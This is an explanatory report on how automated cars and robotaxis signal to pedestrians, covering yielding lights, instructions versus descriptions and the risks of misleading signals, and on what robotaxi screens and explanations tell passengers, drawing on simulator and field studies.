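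Sun and colleagues fitted the dividing line between these cases to 275 encounters from drone footage of junctions without traffic lights, and the result was right about 95% of the time. A matching calculation covers the car. Each of them then gets a score between 0, for waiting, and 1, for going first. With p as the pedestrian's score and c as the car's, their agreement is:

Agreement = c(1 − p) + p(1 − c)

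The display comes on whenever agreement between the pedestrian and the car is below 0.9. If the pedestrian scores 0.95 and the car 0.05, she is going and the car is waiting, so agreement is 0.905 and the display stays off. If both score 0.05, each is waiting for the other, so agreement is only 0.095 and the display comes on.

Sun and colleagues tested the display in virtual reality with 32 people, who were told to cross as quickly as they safely could. When the car yielded, the encounter lasted 10.1 seconds on average with no signal, 8.8 seconds with a signal that always came on at 25 m, and 7.6 seconds with the adaptive signal. People began to cross 6.9, 5.4 and 4.8 seconds, respectively, after first looking at the car. The car took six seconds to stop. If people looked at it from the start, those without a signal typically waited until it had stopped, while those with the adaptive signal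 set off about a second before it stopped, when it would have been roughly 4 m away and still moving at about 2 m/s. As in the button experiment, people saved time by acting on the signal before the car's movement had confirmed it.

With the fixed signal, people said they paid less attention to the rest of the traffic, rating their attention 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 with no signal. With the adaptive display, their attention was close to its level with no signal. In trials where the automated car did not yield, people using the fixed signal left smaller time margins to an ordinary car in the other lane than they did with the adaptive display or no display. Both displays used the words "WALK" and "DON'T WALK", which are instructions, so the results may not apply to a light that only shows what the car is doing. But they are a good reason to measure how a signal affects people's awareness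 of other vehicles.

### "I have seen you" and "I am letting you go"

*Go Ahead, Please!* compared an intention cue with a perception cue on a road on the premises of the Technical University of Munich, among other traffic. The thirty participants, mostly students, thought they were testing the accuracy of GPS tracking. As they walked a set route, they kept meeting a BMW i3 that appeared empty because the driver and an assistant were hidden under seat covers.

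The car had a band of light around it. As an intention cue, the whole band pulsed slowly to mean "I'm letting you go ahead". As a perception cue, a short section lit up and followed the pedestrian to mean "I saw you". A third version combined the pulsing band with a small lamp in the windscreen that shone at the pedestrian. The researchers timed how long people took to step into the road after the car started braking and switched on its light.

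People took 2.30 seconds on average with no signal and 1.41 seconds with the pulsing band. The combination took 1.54 seconds, and its small lamp probably contributed little, since only 13 people noticed it and three mistook it for a camera. The moving section took 1.71 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either no signal or the pulsing band, so the experiment does not establish that the band is better than the moving section. The timings come from only one of the two crossing points, because the other produced unusable data, and the published statistics imply that they cover 23 people.

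A perception cue shows the pedestrian that the car has detected her, but she still has to infer that it will stop. It might drive on, for instance because it has right of way. This could explain why the moving section helped less, if it did. Thirteen participants found the moving section the easiest signal to understand, as many as chose the pulsing band, but ten found it the hardest, compared with six for the pulsing band.

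A pedestrian doesn't need the extra step when she already knows what the car should do. At a marked crossing, where cars have to give way, her main doubt may be whether this one has noticed her. A cyclist alongside a lorry about to turn has the same doubt. De Winter and Dodou also describe an experiment in which people gestured to a simulated car to show that they wanted to cross. When the car displayed "I SEE YOU", they stopped gesturing sooner because they knew it had recognised the gesture. It seems best to choose between the cues according to what people are unsure of. Where no rule determines who goes first, they need to know what the car will do.

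The Munich car approached at 20 km/h, started braking 7 m from the pedestrian and stopped 4 m from her. If these distances are right and the braking was even, it braked at about 5 m/s², as hard as the late-braking car in the Bayesian example did, and stopped in 1.1 seconds. The short stopping time means that people typically stepped out after the car had stopped, with or without a light. The light shortened the time they spent looking at a stationary car and wondering if it would stay there, which could help the pedestrian at the blocked crossing. But the car without a light also braked late and hard, and one that slowed down earlier might have achieved the same benefit.

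The car also stopped in all twelve of each participant's encounters with it, so participants could have learned after a few rounds that it always would. When asked why they had felt well informed about what the car would do next, 16 participants mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned the lights.

### From the headset to the street

Tran and colleagues cite a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, who noticed that virtual reality studies tend to show clear benefits, while trials with physical vehicles produce varied and sometimes inconclusive results. This can be checked for the lights from the Munich experiment, because the European research project interACT had already tried them elsewhere. *Go Ahead, Please!* summarises those trials.

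| Setting | Effect on when people crossed |
|---|---|
| Simulator in Leeds | Earlier with the pulsing band than with no signal, and earlier still with flashing headlights |
| BMW's simulator | No difference between the designs at first, but earlier with the pulsing band once researchers had explained it |
| Test track, Munich | No significant difference between the designs |
| Test track, Turin | Apparently none, though the perception cue seemed to make people more confident |
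| University road, Munich | 0.9 seconds earlier with the pulsing band |

Both test tracks fit the pattern, but the university road does not, and in one of the simulators the benefit appeared only after training. The setting therefore doesn't fully explain the results. Familiarity may matter as much as realism, since in Leeds flashing headlights worked better than the purpose-built light, presumably because people already knew what flashing headlights meant.

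Attention is probably the biggest difference between a headset and a street, because a headset often shows little except the car. Cefkin and colleagues (2019) put a light strip on a car in busy city traffic, and pedestrians often failed to notice it. Shutko and colleagues (2018), also working in real traffic, found that people looked at the car no more often when it had a signal. In a field experiment by Clamann and colleagues (2017), only 12% of participants said a display on the vehicle had influenced their decision to cross.

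Such a trial can miss the benefit of a useful signal. If a light saves 0.9 seconds for the 12% of people who act on it, the average saving is about a tenth of a second. Crossing times in the Munich experiment typically varied by about a second between people, so a trial with 30 people would almost certainly miss an effect of that size. But a signal that most people overlook gives bystanders weak protection, even if it works well for those who see it.

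Headsets may also make a car's movement harder to read. Several people in the button experiment complained about the picture's low resolution. A pedestrian who can't see the car's nose dip or hear its tyres slow down learns less from its movement, so a bright light helps her more. On a real street, she may already know from the movement what the car will do before she notices the light. Experiments could also understate how much a light helps, because few include the rain, glare and parked vans that can hide a real car's movement.

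Tran and colleagues note that laboratory studies usually time reactions and count errors, whereas trials in traffic often ask people for their opinions. These opinions are mostly favourable. Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months, and the 197 staff who gave their views were moderately positive. When Forke and colleagues (2021) tested signals on an automated shuttle in mixed traffic, 17 of 30 pedestrians called them necessary and five called them unnecessary. But approval is poor evidence that a signal changes what people do, because most of Cefkin's participants liked the idea of a light they had not noticed.

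Decisive evidence is scarce. Of the 563 publications that Tran and colleagues classed as mainly about external signals, ten concerned real deployments or tests on the road, and only four studied distracted people. Researchers who watched early driverless cars in public saw people honk at the cars or deliberately obstruct them, behaviour that a controlled crossing experiment would not produce. Tran and colleagues had hoped to combine the results of all these studies statistically, but the studies' measures differed too much. There is therefore no reliable average effect, and the savings of a second or two found in single experiments should not be treated as one.

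### Are outside signals necessary?

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external signals and five in favour. The first argument against is that pedestrians rely mainly on a vehicle's movement and there is no communication gap for signals to fill. Observations of ordinary traffic support the first claim, but the second goes too far, since people do look at drivers, and eye contact changes what they do in front of a slow or waiting car. Two of the arguments in favour rest on this evidence and on the crashes in which people misread a vehicle. They justify a signal for ambiguous moments, but hardly one that runs all the time.

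A more practical objection is that there is no agreed design. By mid-2019 researchers had counted 70, including smiles, moving eyes and laser-like projections. Even cyan, the usual colour, can look green in some shades. As with marker lamps, this is a reason to standardise before cars with many different signals are on the road, but de Winter and Dodou raise the possibility that standardisation will never happen.

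Tran and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that turn signals were once an optional addition to hand signals, until rules fixed their colour and position. Manufacturers can still choose between a simple bulb and a sweeping strip of light, but people know what an indicator means. Rules could likewise set a shared minimum for yielding lights and leave manufacturers some freedom beyond it. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an indicator shows which way a vehicle will turn, which people often cannot see in advance, whereas a yielding light mostly repeats what braking will show a moment later.

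The third objection is that signals distract people, confuse them or make them too trusting. Donald Norman, who had argued for more feedback in cockpits, warned with Emmenegger that messages on the outside of cars would divide people's attention, so they might miss a critical one. Sun's results with the fixed signal fit this worry.

De Winter and Dodou defend these signals, arguing that pedestrians want them and that a display can show more than "stop" and "go". The first point is true, but what people want can differ from what keeps them safe, as the cyclists in Colley's experiment suggest. The second point seems stronger, because a display can show things that careful braking cannot, such as that someone is crossing on the far side of the car, where the driver behind cannot see her.

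Tran and colleagues suggest asking when a signal is needed, for whom and in what form, rather than whether one is needed at all. The evidence so far suggests that a signal is of little use to pedestrians when a car brakes early on an ordinary road, in good light and with clear priority rules. It is more useful when the car is barely moving or has already stopped, or where no rule sets who goes first. Even then, the signal has to match the car's movement.

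Under the risk argument, operators most clearly owe bystanders a warning that a stopped car is about to move. The experiments by De Clercq, Colley, Sun and the Munich team all concentrated on whether people would cross in front of a car that was yielding or, in some cases, driving straight past. None of them measured whether a warning that the car was about to move kept people on the kerb. The research has therefore mostly measured the less important benefit, which is saving time.

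### What robotaxis show

Carmakers have shown much bolder signals on concept cars than they have put on the road. Tran and colleagues list 29 concepts for passenger cars, including a Jaguar with virtual eyes and an Audi that would spell "Stop!" with a laser. They found only ten signalling systems in use on passenger vehicles, most of them far plainer. Navya and Drive.ai experimented with text, symbols and emoji on early shuttles and robotaxis.

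Waymo has gone further than most of its competitors. In 2013 Google, where Waymo began, filed the first known patent for notifying pedestrians. In 2020 Waymo added a dome of lights to the roof of its cars, which displayed an identifier to help riders find the right car. By 2023 the dome could also show yellow and green symbols to warn that people were crossing or getting in or out. Other messages warned cyclists that a door was about to open, and the cars also had audio alerts for communicating with emergency crews. In 2025 the company added legally required reversing beeps.

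These messages differ from the ones researchers have tested most. A cyclist coming up behind a parked robotaxi cannot tell from its movement that a passenger is reaching for the door handle, because the car isn't moving. The warning reaches her while she can still brake or steer around the door. The symbol for people crossing similarly alerts road users to someone they may not be able to see. Both messages give people information they cannot get by watching the car, which is a better reason for a display than repeating that the car is slowing down.

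Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Tran and colleagues' survey found no documented, widely used external signals on Baidu's and Pony.ai's cars, which communicate mainly through their movement. WeRide, also Chinese, uses a conventional horn, as local drivers do. The survey covered only English-language publications and ended in 2025, so it may have missed some Chinese signals and omits later changes.

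Large fleets operate without a yielding light, but pedestrians may still be worse off without one. Crash statistics do not include people who hesitate at the kerb or give up and walk to the next junction. Lighting rules and worries about liability also give companies reasons to keep signals simple. A better test would be to film the same crossings before and after an operator switches on a signal, and measure how long people wait, how often they turn back and how close they come to other cars.

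## Describing the vehicle or instructing the pedestrian

An operator that puts a yielding signal on its cars has to decide whether the signal should describe the car ("I am stopping") or instruct the pedestrian ("walk"). A car could show either at the same moment and for the same reason. The description is right if the car stops, but whether the instruction is right also depends on what everyone else on the road does.

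### Why instructions seem clearer

Instructions tend to do well in tests of how clear a signal is. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) used a green walking person and a yellow hand because this pair had performed best in an online comparison with 200 participants. Many pedestrians already know the two symbols from American traffic lights. An instruction also leaves the pedestrian less to work out. Someone who reads "I am stopping" still has to conclude that the car will stop before it reaches her and that she can therefore cross.

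A description can also be unclear about whose behaviour it refers to, especially if it uses colours or symbols. A red light on the front of a car might mean that the car is stopping or that the pedestrian should stop. Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt (2022) call this aspect of a message its *perspective*. Designers cannot fully control which perspective people adopt. Holländer and colleagues cite research in which some people took an external cue as an instruction to cross and others took it as a sign of what the car was going to do.

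The tests probably favour instructions. With only one car and one pedestrian, "walk" is right whenever "I am stopping" is, so the tests don't penalise the instruction for claiming more. Reviews of the wider research, such as the one by Tran and colleagues, instead favour cues that make the car's intent clear.

### Two pedestrians and a second car

Suppose a robotaxi is in the near lane of a two-lane, one-way street. Ruth is waiting to cross 40 m ahead, and the robotaxi starts braking evenly from 36 km/h to stop for her. Tom is on the same kerb, 15 m closer to the robotaxi, and sees the same display. A second car, with a human driver, is approaching in the far lane at 50 km/h.

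If the display reads "I am stopping", the message is true for both pedestrians, but Tom may think the car will stop before it gets to him. It will actually pass him after about three seconds, still doing 22 km/h. If he steps out one second after the display comes on, he will be 2.5 m into the road by then, in the car's path. The robotaxi is about 16 m away when he steps out and needs less than 6 m to stop under hard braking, so it can probably still stop before it reaches him.

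It cannot do the same for Ruth in the far lane. She gets there about three seconds after leaving the kerb, and the stationary robotaxi hides her from the other driver until the last moment. That driver needs about 28 m to stop and covers half of that during a one-second reaction time.

| Who sees the signal | "I am stopping" | "Walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, in the near lane | Right | Right |
| Ruth, in the far lane | Says nothing about the second car, though she may forget to look | Wrong |
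| Tom | True, but misleading if he thinks the car will stop before it reaches him | Wrong |
| The driver of the second car | A useful hint that someone may be crossing | Confusing, because it is meant for someone else |

The instruction is bad advice for both pedestrians even though nothing in the robotaxi has failed. The description misleads Tom only if he draws a further conclusion from it, which is easy to do.

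A car could avoid some of this by aiming its signal at one person, such as with a light visible only from where Ruth stands. It could also wait to signal "walk" until its sensors show that the far lane is clear, since those on its roof may detect the second car before Ruth sees it. The instruction would then be right more often, but the operator would be vouching for a driver who might change lanes or speed up a moment later.

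The cars could also coordinate. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* tested this in virtual reality with 32 people. They felt safer and crossed more cautiously when the cars' displays worked together, although red signals caused confusion and discomfort. Wintersberger, Löcken and Dey (2024), in *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users*, describe a related augmented reality experiment where pedestrians saw each car's response and a single clear signal to cross. This may reduce the mental effort of dealing with several cars. Neither system would help Ruth, because the second car has a human driver and is not part of any network.

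Researchers have studied such scenes much less than the wording of messages. Tran and colleagues counted 89 publications on what the message should be, but only 43 on several pedestrians or vehicles and 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust.

### When people rely on a wrong signal

Holländer's team studied what pedestrians do when a car's display contradicts its behaviour. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 80, each met an automated car 12 times in virtual reality. A waste container blocked the pavement, and a banknote lay in the road as an extra reason to step out. For half the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth encounter. The car either showed the green person and drove on, or showed the yellow hand and stopped.

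In all 207 encounters without an error, people crossed when they saw the green person and waited when they saw the hand. In the nine encounters with an error, nobody crossed, including those who saw the hand on a car that had stopped completely. Trust fell sharply but recovered in the next encounter. Afterwards, seven of the nine people who had seen the error said the car had behaved as they expected.

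This could mean that people notice a fault, respond sensibly and move on, or that they forget a warning too quickly. Only four or five participants saw a false "walk" signal, which is too few to show that people are safe from one.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, gave 60 participants much more practice, with 50 trials each in a room-sized simulator where they could walk across a virtual single-lane road. Participants knew that a bright, pulsing band of light meant the car was yielding, so the signal described the car's behaviour rather than instructing them. For one group the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other a second after. In the 37th and 50th trials, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h and arrived less than three seconds later.

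The analysis left out seven people who had often walked in front of cars that were not yielding. Of the remaining 53, 19 were on the road when the car passed in the first failed trial. Those who walked out had started as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car was not slowing down. Before that trial, almost nobody in this group had been on the road when a car drove past without yielding, so the light seems to have caused them to walk out.

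The result is consistent with Holländer's. If 36% of people step out in front of a car with a false signal, there is still an 11% to 17% chance that none of four or five people will.

Showing the light later did not protect people. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to cause more mistakes, but the two groups did about equally badly in the first failure. In the second failure, five of the 25 people with the late light were on the road, compared with none of the 28 with the early light. The team suggests that people with the early light had learned to wait for the car to slow down, while the others had too little time to do so.

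Such a failure can happen even when the car has no fault. If the robotaxi turns on its yielding light for Ruth, Tom sees it too, even though the car will drive past him. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a signal may be for someone else. That seems sensible, but the teaching cannot reach everyone.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested another common cause of error. In virtual reality, a car slowed down either to yield to the pedestrian or to join a queue at a red traffic light further on. Depending on the trial, the car gave no signal, displayed a slowly pulsing band or flashed its headlights. The researchers did not explain the signals, but earlier research had found that people associate both with "I am giving way". The signals came on whenever the car started braking, so they were misleading in the one encounter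 in five where it was joining the queue.

The 29 people in the analysis could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart. With no signal, they crossed in front of the approaching car, when it was 6 to 39 m away, in 21% of encounters if it was yielding and 11% if it was not. With flashing headlights, these figures rose to 34% and 17%. Eleven of the 14 collisions happened with flashing headlights, in about 6% of the encounters in which a car with that signal was heading for the queue. The rate was below 1% in the other two conditions combined. Only five people were involved in the collisions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

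The familiar signal could therefore mislead people more than the new one. This is a reason to be wary of clarity scores, because when people understand a signal at once, they can act on it before checking it. A narrower description, such as "I am braking", might help. It would have been true every time in this experiment, although some people would probably still have read it as an invitation to cross.

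Participants became more careful after a few misleading encounters. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* that repeated errors also lower trust. They showed videos of a car in a car park to 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 people aged 65 to 77. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield and the pedestrian could cross. The light was correct in the first 18 videos and wrong in six of the next 18.

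Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.75 after an introduction to the signals, 5.32 after the correct videos and 4.04 after the block with errors. Older participants trusted the light more overall than younger participants did (5.17 compared with 4.29). The drop in trust after the errors did not differ significantly between the age groups, but older participants' ratings of the light's usefulness fell less. That is worrying because older pedestrians are more likely to suffer severe injuries in a crash. But the study measured opinions of videos, so it does not show that older people would be more likely to walk in front of the car.

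A light that is wrong in a third of encounters gives people plenty of chances to learn that it can be wrong. Real faults should be much rarer, which is safer but gives people fewer chances to learn. If a signal is wrong once in 10,000 encounters and a pedestrian sees it ten times a day, she will meet her first error after nearly three years on average. By then she will have seen thousands of correct signals and have good reason to trust it. A city with a million such encounters a day would have about 100 wrong signals daily. The operator can count these errors across its fleet, but a pedestrian has almost no way to find out how common they are.

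### Warnings about crossing risk

Some researchers have tried a *crossing-risk warning*, which is neither a plain description nor a plain instruction. It shows how dangerous it would be to cross in front of a particular car, based on how soon the car will arrive. In *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025), a green light means the car is at least 5.1 seconds away, yellow means between 3.7 and 5.1 seconds, and red means less than 3.7 seconds. The warning is meant to help people choose a gap in the traffic, so the car need not yield.

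The arrival time describes the car, but the risk also depends on how fast the pedestrian walks. At 1.2 m/s, a pedestrian crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.9 seconds. A person with a walking frame moving at half that speed needs 5.8 seconds, so the light could be green when she does not have time to cross, which is the same weakness that "walk" has.

In *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested the warnings on 24 people, who watched videos of lines of cars and chose gaps of two to six seconds. None, half or all of the cars had the lights. Participants also had to notice occasional sounds, and the researchers estimated their spare attention from their brain responses.

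When every car had the lights, people distinguished more sharply between short and long gaps than when no car had them, and their mental workload and awareness of the situation did not change significantly. When only half the cars had the lights, workload was higher and awareness was lower than when all did, and people crossed less often in front of the cars with lights. *Assessing the Impact* cites an earlier finding that people in mixed traffic made less safe decisions in front of the cars without lights.

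Any city that adopts the warnings would go through this mixed stage, probably for many years. Robotaxis also make up far less than half of traffic, and the experiment does not show what happens when one car in a hundred has the lights. An operator that introduced the lights now would be relying on a benefit that appeared only when every car had them.

A simpler display may work almost as well. *Assessing the Impact* compared the three-colour display with five reduced versions, again with 24 people, and found that a green light alone gave comparable results, although it is also the version closest to an instruction to walk.

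It would be safer to show only "wait". If that instruction is wrong, the pedestrian loses a few seconds, like the people in Holländer's experiment who stood and looked at a stationary car. But *Assessing the Impact* cites a suggestion that people obey prohibitions less readily than permissions, particularly once they have decided to cross. Also, if cars show "wait" when it is dangerous to cross, a dark display starts to look like permission. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* notes that researchers have hardly studied what people infer when a signal does not come on.

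### Who answers for a signal that someone followed

If Ruth obeys "walk" and the second car hits her, that car's driver may be at fault for passing a stopped car at speed, and Ruth could have looked. But the operator seems to share the responsibility, because it chose a message implying that a lane it did not control was safe.

If an operator chose the instruction on its car's sign because pedestrians reliably follow it, which keeps traffic moving, it cannot then blame them for obeying. Replying that everyone knows to look before crossing is therefore a weak defence. A driver who waves someone into danger may have made a single hasty mistake, but an operator can test its message in advance and repeats it at thousands of crossings.

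Lee and colleagues note that British drivers commonly use a similar informal signal, flashing their headlights to give way, although the Highway Code does not accept this use. Under the Code, drivers should flash only to show that they are there, and others should not assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. A robotaxi operator that used the signal because people understand it as "go ahead" would be breaking the first rule, so it could hardly rely on the second.

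Descriptions can mislead people too, so a critic could argue that they deserve no better treatment than instructions. The light that drew 19 people into the road was a description, and a true statement can mislead Tom. Experiments have now produced such mistakes, so an operator can foresee them, and "we only said we were stopping" is not a complete defence.

The two messages still differ in what the operator can do about a mistake. The operator controls whether its own car stops. If Tom is standing between the car and Ruth, the car can delay the signal until it has passed him, and it can brake if he steps out anyway. But the car can't make it safe to follow a "walk" instruction in the far lane.

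The case for descriptions therefore rests on what an operator can guarantee, not on proof that they cause fewer injuries. Holländer's team tested false instructions and Kaleefathullah's team tested a false description, but neither compared the two wordings under the same failure. Until someone makes that comparison, an operator that chooses "I am stopping" should assume that many people will read it as "walk", and plan for everyone who can see the display as well as the person the car is stopping for.

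## Explaining the ride to passengers

Passengers rarely need instructions on a normal ride, because they have nothing to do. The operator mainly has to decide how much to tell them about what the car has detected, what it will do and why. Robotaxi companies already put much of this on a screen. It is less clear whether the screen helps passengers, because most studies measured how participants felt and many took place in simulators.

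### What robotaxi screens show

Waymo chose the main features of its passenger screen early. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, a 2019 interview with the company's design lead Ryan Powell, describes a screen that shows a simplified map, with the car's planned path in green and nearby vehicles as flat blue rectangles. Pedestrians and cyclists appear in more detail because the software draws them from the car's laser measurements. Riders can see people's arms and legs move and can tell if someone is in a wheelchair.

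Short messages accompany the map, on topics such as traffic lights, speed limits, trip progress and the reason for a stop. In an example Waymo gave the same year, a rider whose car has stopped for longer than usual sees "yielding to pedestrians". The company uses sound sparingly, for instance when the car brakes suddenly for something the passenger cannot see.

An earlier version drew other vehicles from laser points too. The laser reflects only off the surfaces facing the robotaxi, so these vehicles looked half finished, and Powell's team worried that riders would doubt how well the car perceived its surroundings. The rectangles solved this problem but hid how little of each vehicle the laser had picked up. This probably did no harm, since the software can avoid a van without measuring its far side. But the designers chose what to show partly for its effect on trust, so a tidy map is weak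 evidence that the car has interpreted the scene correctly.

Chinese robotaxis have similar displays. Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, studied a service in Guangzhou whose headrest screens showed the planned path, all detected road users, traffic lights, lane markings and temporary cones. Riders can usually also follow the route and the remaining travel time. The route is one of the few things on the screen that passengers can easily check themselves, and some of the people Deng and He interviewed valued seeing it because it showed that the car was not taking a detour to raise the fare.

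### Detections, plans and reasons

*Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting) to people who deal with automated cars. For example, a passenger may ask whether the car has detected the pedestrian ahead, which is different from asking whether it will stop. The table applies the three levels to the robotaxi that stopped because of a traffic cone.

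| Message | Example | What the passenger can do with it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car has detected | A cone appears on the map | Compare the map with the view from the window | Whether the cone is why the car stopped |
| What the car will do | "Waiting here for about two minutes" | Stay seated, or phone ahead | Why it is waiting |
| Why | "Stopped: possible lane closure" | Judge whether the stop makes sense | How long it will last |

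A map showing a dozen objects leaves the passenger to guess which one matters. To explain what the car is doing, the software has to pick one. In *A Transparency Paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built that does this in a driving simulator. It uses a decision tree, a model that makes a prediction by applying a series of simple tests.

1. The tree receives a description of the car's surroundings and predicts what the car will do.
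2. The software compares this prediction with the car's actual behaviour.
3. If they match, it traces the tests that led to the prediction and keeps the most important ones.
4. It fits these into a template, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane".
5. If they don't match, fixed rules choose a reason from the simulator's own record of the scene.

The tree predicts the car's behaviour from outside the driving software, so the reason it gives is plausible but may not be why the software stopped the car. A real car also has no perfect record of the scene. An operator could test such explanations by replaying the stop in simulation without the cyclist, and if the car still stops, the explanation was wrong.

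### Actions and reasons

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) put 64 drivers in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. They drove badly when they heard only what the car was doing and most safely when they heard both, but hearing both also caused more negative feelings.

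A passenger doesn't drive, so hearing both messages no longer improves safety, but it may still irritate her. She can also feel the car braking, so "Car is braking" tells her almost nothing new. Giving passengers only the reason therefore seems better, at least for movements they can feel. It would be different for a manoeuvre that hasn't started, such as a lane change that might spill someone's coffee.

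*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley et al., 2022) compared displays of what a car had detected, what it predicted other road users would do, and what it planned to do. In the online study, 216 people watched a video of a real drive with this information drawn on a simulated windscreen. They rated the displays of predictions worse than the other two. Those who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities, although the drive was the same.

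This supports Powell's worry about the half-drawn cars. People judge how well a car drives partly by how good its graphics are, so an operator could raise trust by improving the graphics without improving the car. The team also found signs of overtrust in the overall results. But a video can't frighten anyone much, so the ratings may not match what people would feel in a moving car.

### Vague, specific and wrong explanations

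More detailed explanations give passengers more chances to notice a mistake. Omeiza and colleagues tested this with 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. A voice announced what was on the road and why the car acted. On one ride it was vague, calling every vehicle a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two it was specific but made mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had a mistake in one of its 22 announcements, and the other had mistakes in 12 of 24. The car never broke a traffic rule or hit anything.

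| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Passengers were more anxious on the ride with frequent mistakes than on either of the other two. But they felt almost exactly as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. The difference was 0.04 points and not statistically significant, although the paper's summary reports that vague explanations made people feel less safe. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, also found that detail had no significant effect on perceived safety, though specific explanations made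 people more inclined to take over. Neither result gives operators much reason to add detail for its own sake.

One participant on the ride with many mistakes wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions. The explanations had made this person worry about supervising the car, even though they had no way to control it.

Vague messages that hide a car's harmless mistakes from passengers could keep trust high when it should fall. A car that misidentifies half of what it meets ought to worry people, even if passengers, unlike engineers and remote staff, can do nothing but worry when they learn that it took a van for a bus. The experiment deliberately separated the mistakes from the driving, but on a real street a car that cannot recognise a green light may also drive badly.

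Both arguments have some force, and an operator can largely satisfy both by giving only as much detail as the system reliably gets right. The voice in the experiment spoke about once every 12 seconds, which would mean about 200 announcements in a 40-minute ride. Suppose the car can tell that something is in its lane 99.9% of the time, but can name the object only 95% of the time. Naming the object would produce about ten mistakes per ride, while saying only "something is in my lane" would produce about one every five rides. This should not hide serious faults, because passengers would still hear frequent mistakes if the car often failed to detect objects at all.

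Vague displays can also frustrate passengers. *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some riders in Guangzhou complained because the screen drew bicycles and tricycles identically, although they differ a lot in size. The software may have distinguished between them, but riders could not tell from the picture whether it had.

Accurate technical detail can still be useless to a passenger. One of Deng and He's interviewees saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and had no idea what it meant. She said it could have been quite scary if she had been more nervous. The message might have helped a technician, but a passenger would need to know whether the car could still drive safely and whether the ride would continue.

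### When passengers want an explanation

People want explanations most when something seems to be going wrong. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), participants watched 38 short driving videos, imagined themselves as passengers and rated how necessary an explanation was. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), they favoured explanations in near-crashes and emergencies.

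Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain*, tested timing on real roads, with an experimenter standing in for the automation. A mixed-reality display showed passengers what the car had detected, which parts of the scene its software was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky traffic. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and situational awareness without adding to mental effort, even though it gave no reasons. Passengers preferred to see the information in risky moments, and the team suggests using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show it.

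This sensibly avoids constant commentary, but the software that estimates the risk may miss the same hazard that the driving software misses. It may also detect no risk during a long wait behind a parked lorry, when a passenger may start to wonder whether the car has broken down. A display that responds to risk should therefore also respond to long stops and to passengers' questions.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* describes a study by Haspiel and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear the explanation before the car acted. A robotaxi can explain a planned lane change in advance, but not an emergency stop, because at 50 km/h it would travel 28 m during a two-second sentence. An explanation after hard braking can still help the passenger decide whether to stay in her seat.

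### Rides in real driverless taxis

Xie and colleagues ran their experiment in a commercial robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, rather than in a simulator, where passengers know they cannot crash. Sixteen people who had never been in a driverless robotaxi took two rides each on a 15 km loop. On one ride they could see the planned path and detected objects on the screen, and on the other a cover hid both.

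Riding in the car significantly increased trust and made the car seem more predictable, but the display had no significant effect on either. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.55 points over the first ride, whether or not the display was visible. It was still 0.38 points above its starting level before the second ride and 0.59 points above it afterwards, so the second ride added little. Riders' sense that they could predict the car's behaviour rose by 1.46 points over a ride. They seem to have learned what the car was like from how it drove, much as pedestrians do.

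Such displays may still be useful despite this result. With 16 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The participants also had little chance to look at the map, which was at the edge of a screen showing documentaries. Their pay depended on answering questions about the films, and an experimenter sat beside them and reminded them to watch. All the rides went smoothly, so there was little to explain, and the display gave no reasons.

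Xie and colleagues also tested whether seeing the planned path reduces motion sickness, a benefit that does not depend on trust. Passengers get sick more easily than drivers, probably because they are worse at anticipating the car's movements. The participants were chosen because they were prone to motion sickness, and their symptom scores typically rose by about seven points without the display and two with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and ratings taken every minute during the rides showed no effect. The path showed where the car would turn but not when it would brake, so a display that also showed braking might do better.

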